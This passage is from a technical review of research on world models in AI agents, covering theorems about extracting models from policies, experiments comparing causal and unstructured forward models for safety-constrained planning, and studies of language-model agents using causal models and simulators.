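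This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the agent has learned a model of each building. The robot could store a single bit, "left building" or "right building", and follow a fixed rule for each. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that separating the buildings in memory doesn't determine their transition probabilities.

Their other theorem shows how to reconstruct the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory is also good enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of extra "probe" goals. But they define the probe goals so that these values are averages over the possible next states, so an agent that can predict all these values already has the information needed to predict the next state. The theorem gives a way to extract that information, but little independent reason to expect an agent to have it.

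Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion about agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden environments can look the same to such an agent for every goal up to a given depth, so low regret doesn't always reveal the underlying transition probabilities. But to achieve low regret, the agent must have a memory that distinguishes histories when they require clearly different predictions.

### Is the recovered model used for planning?

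*General agents contain world models* states that it proves a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could, for example, consist of an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. If its actions were good enough, the procedure with the red and blue buttons would recover accurate transition probabilities from the table, even though the agent never simulated the future.

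The information can also be in a form that the agent can't use for anything else. If the agent is a lookup table, an observer can use the probabilities recovered from it to calculate the effect of a new combination of actions, but the table has no entry for a goal that its author left out. A planner with an explicit model can handle such a goal by running a new simulation. A large table is an unlikely design, and a neural network that must handle a huge number of goals may well be more efficient if it represents the environment once and reuses that representation. This argument about how networks learn is plausible, but it isn't part of any of these proofs.

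Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the current state, which is one part of what a planner needs. It doesn't show that the network simulated future moves to choose between them.

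An agent may also have an accurate model but make mistakes when it plans, so an observer who looks only at its choices will underestimate what it knows. If the agent's choices closely fit its beliefs, the extraction procedure recovers those beliefs even when they are wrong. An overseer could use this to discover that a planner wrongly thinks a dangerous action is safe, unless the danger is too rare to affect its choices.

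## Experiments comparing planners with and without causal structure

Even if every successful agent ends up with a model of its world, designers must still decide whether to build in causal structure or let a general-purpose network learn it. Madapathi compared the two options in artificial systems small enough to calculate the true result of every action.

The planner stays the same throughout except for its forward model, which predicts the results of actions. In each episode, the planner has six candidate actions. It simulates each for three steps, acting only at the first, and discards any predicted to push a "safety" variable over its limit. If no candidates remain, it takes no action. Otherwise, it picks the one with the best predicted value of a goal variable.

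Five of the systems have 10 variables and two have 20, with random arrows between the variables. Each variable's next value depends on the current values of its direct causes, plus noise. The safety variable is always the one with the most direct and indirect causes, so the planner has to trace how effects spread.

All the models learned from 10,000 steps of data. At about half of these steps, the experiment set a randomly chosen variable to a random value. Unlike the hospital's records, these data contain no confounded choices, so the study tests whether causal structure helps a planner that already has suitable data.

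The structured model has a separate small network for each variable, and a learned graph determines which other variables each network takes as input. Training penalises every arrow in the graph, which removes unnecessary ones. An action replaces the network of the variable it sets. The three comparison models each feed the whole state and the action into a single network. One is an autoencoder, which compresses the state first, one is a recurrent network in the style of the reinforcement-learning system Dreamer, and one is a small Transformer.

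The rival models might do badly only because they have to learn what "set variable 4 to 1.2" means, so Madapathi also ran them with a wrapper that applies such settings directly. The model predicts the next state as if nobody had acted, the wrapper overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model makes its next prediction from the resulting state. This method is exact in these systems because an action affects other variables only one step later.

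The main score is the excess rate of safety violations,

excess = (v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle)

where v is the planner's violation rate, v_oracle is the rate for a planner that knows the true equations, and v_none is the rate for one that assumes actions change nothing. In one 20-variable system these rates were 14.9%, 6.3% and 30.3%, so the structured model's excess was 8.6/24.0, or 0.36. The table shows averages over systems. Where there are two figures, the second is the score with the wrapper.

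| Forward model | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.72 → 0.57 |
| Dreamer-style | 0.49 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.36 | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Transformer | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.37 | 0.81 → 0.59 |
| Structured, learned latent variables | 0.68 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.28 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

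The structured model's lead over the best rival in the first column (0.25 against 0.31) is within noise, since it was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. Its lead on actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training, is more convincing (0.18 against 0.28, and safer in 13 of 15 runs). On 20 variables, its lead (0.41 against 0.53) is no bigger than the standard error of the difference and comes from only two graphs.

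The structured model's predictions were more accurate than its rivals' in all 396 paired comparisons, and it found the true graph every time in the 10-variable systems. Giving it the true graph from the start lowered its excess only to 0.24 on 10 variables and 0.34 on 20. Most of its remaining violations come from noisy observations and imperfectly learned mechanisms, which knowing the true graph does not correct.

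### Why structure helps with new actions

Madapathi attributes the advantage on two-variable actions to modularity. Suppose a system has ten on/off variables and each depends on two others. The system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but each mechanism has only 2² = 4 combinations of inputs, so there are 40 cases to learn. A new action may put the system into an unfamiliar state even though every mechanism receives a combination of inputs that has occurred before. The model can then predict the result by combining mechanisms it learned separately.

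This fails if the action sets two variables to values that never appeared together in the training data and a third variable depends on both. The mechanism for that third variable then has to extrapolate, as an unstructured network would.

Several variants of the model show which parts of the structure mattered. Without the penalty on arrows, the excess for two-variable actions rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on 10 variables and from 0.40 to 0.53 on 20, so a sparse graph does help. It isn't the whole explanation, though. With only 500 steps of data, training had not yet removed a single arrow, and the structured model still scored 0.29 on two-variable actions, compared with 0.48 for the best rival without the wrapper. (The wrapper roughly halves that gap.)

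Replacing the structured model's built-in do-operator with a version that had to learn the effect of setting a variable made almost no difference (0.26 instead of 0.25). Correct action semantics mattered more for the competing models. The wrapper alone closed 50% to 70% of their gap to the structured model on 20 variables, and between 20% and just under 50% on 10 variables. A designer who knows which variables an action sets can get this benefit without learning a graph.

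### The same structure over the wrong variables

The worst planner in the study had the same architecture as the best one, except that an encoder first turned the observations into latent variables. The model applied an action on observed variable 4 to latent variable 4, though nothing in the training made the two correspond.

Suppose a machine has a temperature of 20 and a pressure of 5, and the encoder happens to store their sum, 25, and their difference, 15. An action should set the temperature to 30 and leave the pressure unchanged. If the model instead sets the first latent variable to 30, the decoder will output a temperature of 22.5 and a pressure of 7.5. The encoder has lost no information, but the intervention sets the sum instead of the temperature.

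In the 20-variable systems, the latent model's graph had 62 wrong arrows on average, versus about three for the model that used the observed variables. Removing the penalty on arrows reduced the latent model's excess in the 10-variable systems from 0.68 to 0.35, about as much as the wrapper did. Sparse structure thus helped only if it connected the right variables and otherwise did harm, so the choice of variables was the most important of the three ingredients here.

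This variant also explains a claim that Madapathi has withdrawn. An earlier version of the paper reported violation rates of 0.5% for a latent causal model and 18% for a Transformer. Madapathi later reran the code and found that the causal model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The paper had reported a distance of 8 from the true graph as evidence of precise learning, but an empty graph has the same distance because the true graph had 8 arrows.

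The failure did not show up in the old task because every candidate action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. A model could pass if it had learned only that a variable takes the value it is set to. The dangerous values also lay outside the range seen in training, and when Madapathi moved them into that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A planner can evidently appear far safer than other planners without having learned any causal structure.

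The new study is much more careful, but it has a single author, uses small artificial systems, and did not tune the competing methods for the task. Its conditions are also the most favourable possible for the structured model, because the systems follow the same type of equation as the model, every variable is visible, and the target of every action is known.

### Planners built on language models

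Language-model agents often work through separate modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery services, where an action in one changes what is possible in another. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, describes CausalCompose, a system for such agents. CausalCompose searches execution logs for actions in one module that repeatedly precede a change in another, and records these as causal links. When the language model proposes an action, CausalCompose checks its prerequisites, predicts its effects along the links, and has the model revise the action if a prerequisite is missing or there is a conflict. After the action, it compares the result with the prediction.

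CausalCompose accepts a link after one successful check. If each check has a 20% chance of detecting a real link, the chance that 20 checks all miss it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Song and Cai prove a bound of this kind on missed links, but they have no matching guarantee against false ones.

The experiments used household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld and customer service tasks for a shop and an airline in τ-bench. The sequence model predicts from past trajectories without any causal links.

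| Tasks completed | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Sequence model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correlations between modules | 35.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose did best in every test, but the results for the agent with the true graph, in the row above, make it hard to credit causal structure. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so that agent completed 57 of them and an agent with no world model completed 56. On the airline tasks, the agent with the true graph did worse than the sequence model. CausalCompose's graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so its lead over that agent must come from the checks, the revisions and the feedback. The reported scores don't include a planner with the same checks and a non-causal graph, a comparison that would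 show how much the causal links contribute.

Presentation mattered at least as much. In a smaller test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75%, without changing the graph. Agents seem to have benefited from knowing what an action requires and changes, in a form the language model can use when it decides.

Most of the scores lack confidence intervals, and Song and Cai say that such results are targeted comparisons, not precise rankings. With 134 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about six percentage points. The 12-point lead over the sequence model is therefore about two standard errors, and the 8-point lead over having no world model is little more than one.

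The simulations show a much larger effect. As a hidden common cause of action and outcome grew stronger, the sequence model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.040. But this setup guarantees that observing an action and taking it predict different outcomes. An agent that chooses its actions from what it has observed may not face this problem.

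Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Meet Causality*, also connected a language model to a causal world model, one learned from the environment. On their project page, they report that this planner consistently beat a plain language-model planner, most clearly on longer plans. The environments were fairly simple, and the method needed labelled causal variables. The labels link the model's variables to the things that actions change, a link that Madapathi's latent model lacked.

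An accurate forward model does little to help an agent that doesn't use it properly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulator in which they could try out actions before committing to them. In the four tasks that involved acting, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its interventional predictions were correct.

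Most of the models did slightly worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and when models did use it, they misused the predictions about 15% of the time. Qian and colleagues attribute most failures to models asking poor questions, misreading the results or ignoring them when planning. The GPT-5 models, the newest OpenAI models in the test, didn't show the general decline, so later models may well use simulators better. Madapathi's planner avoids the problem because its program simulates every candidate and applies a fixed rule to the results.

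### Simulators that ignore the action

Many robot planners use a learned simulator that predicts future images, or a compressed version of them, from the current image and a proposed action. If its training data come from experts, the simulator may learn what experts do in place of what actions do. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, write the transitions in such data as

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

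where π is the expert's policy. If the expert nearly always takes the same action in a state, a model can fit the data well with the left-hand side alone and ignore the action it receives.

Nam and colleagues use the example of Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. An expert who is far from the block almost always moves towards it. Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action with nine others and measured how much the model's prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. The model failed when the task was to avoid the block, even though its training data included every position and every movement. Missing combinations of state and action are enough to cause this failure, even without a hidden confounder.

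They built eight such tasks, in which each part of the state and each action is familiar but the combinations are rare. To rule out poor vision as the cause, they also trained three predictors on the objects' true positions. With these predictors, planning was as good as before or better when the agent only had to move through free space, but worse whenever it had to handle objects. Prediction errors in the object-handling tasks often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

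Modularity may explain this. Movement through free space follows the same rule wherever the block is, so a model can reuse that rule. Contact makes the effect of an action depend on the positions of several things at once. Nam and colleagues prove that new combinations need not cause errors if each mechanism has few inputs, those inputs appeared in training, and the mechanism was learned correctly. Sparse structure might therefore prevent the failure they observed, but their experiments didn't test this because none of the models had explicit mechanisms of this kind.

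Accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to planning in other tests too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, found that planning success in three environments depended much more on how well one could infer the action from the model's representation of a real transition than on the usual prediction loss. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a model can predict recorded transitions accurately but rank candidate actions wrongly. In *stable-worldmodel* (2026), successful and failed plans had largely overlapping prediction errors, and even mild visual changes sharply reduced most models' success.

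One can address missing actions without giving the simulator a causal graph. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, use the ratio

α(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

where π is the planner's policy and π_b is the policy that produced the data. An action that the planner always takes in a scene, but that appears in 1% of the recordings of such scenes, has a ratio of 100. Their bound on regret multiplies the model's error by a distance based on these ratios, so a small error can be costly when the planner favours rare actions.

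CURE uses this test to decide which choices to trust. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, the trusted decisions had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the predicted videos did not identify the good decisions. When the test fails, CURE gives rare actions more weight in training or collects new recordings of them. Suppose there are 10,000 recordings, a policy picks at random among five actions, and CURE allows the policy to pick an action at most 10 times as often as it appears in the recordings. The policy picks each action 20% of the time, so each must make up at least 2% of the recordings, or 200. An action with 50 recordings needs about 150 more.

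Kim and colleagues assume that the conditional probabilities in the data equal the interventional ones. CURE can therefore detect that an action is rare, but it could rely on a confounded estimate if there were many recordings.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

To collect the right data, an agent must know how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating recordings of someone else's experiments.

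Each recorded episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but in the tests it was the main way to influence E, and the agent had to discover this by experiment. The agent earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than those of simple rules such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value.

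Imitation worked here because the expert started out ignorant of the graph and learned it from experiments that the imitator could also see, so the expert's actions carried no hidden information about the graph. In the prize-or-frog problem, imitating the expert led to self-delusion because that expert already knew where the prize was. The agent also had to intervene in the new system for itself during the test, because observing it was not enough.

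The agent transferred a procedure for finding and using causal structure, rather than a particular graph. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. But the designers had supplied the variables, a separate action for setting each one, and demonstrations by a near-perfect experimenter.

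Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of these features mattered. It could then handle cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

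Later tests have been less encouraging. Many use a "blicket detector", a machine that responds to certain objects, which the subject has to identify by trying them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents reliably found the rule when any one of several objects was enough, but failed when the machine needed two objects together. Adults show the same bias, and young children show less of it when they explore. According to the 2026 paper, no system tested by then had shown that it could revise its set of hypotheses when none of them fitted.
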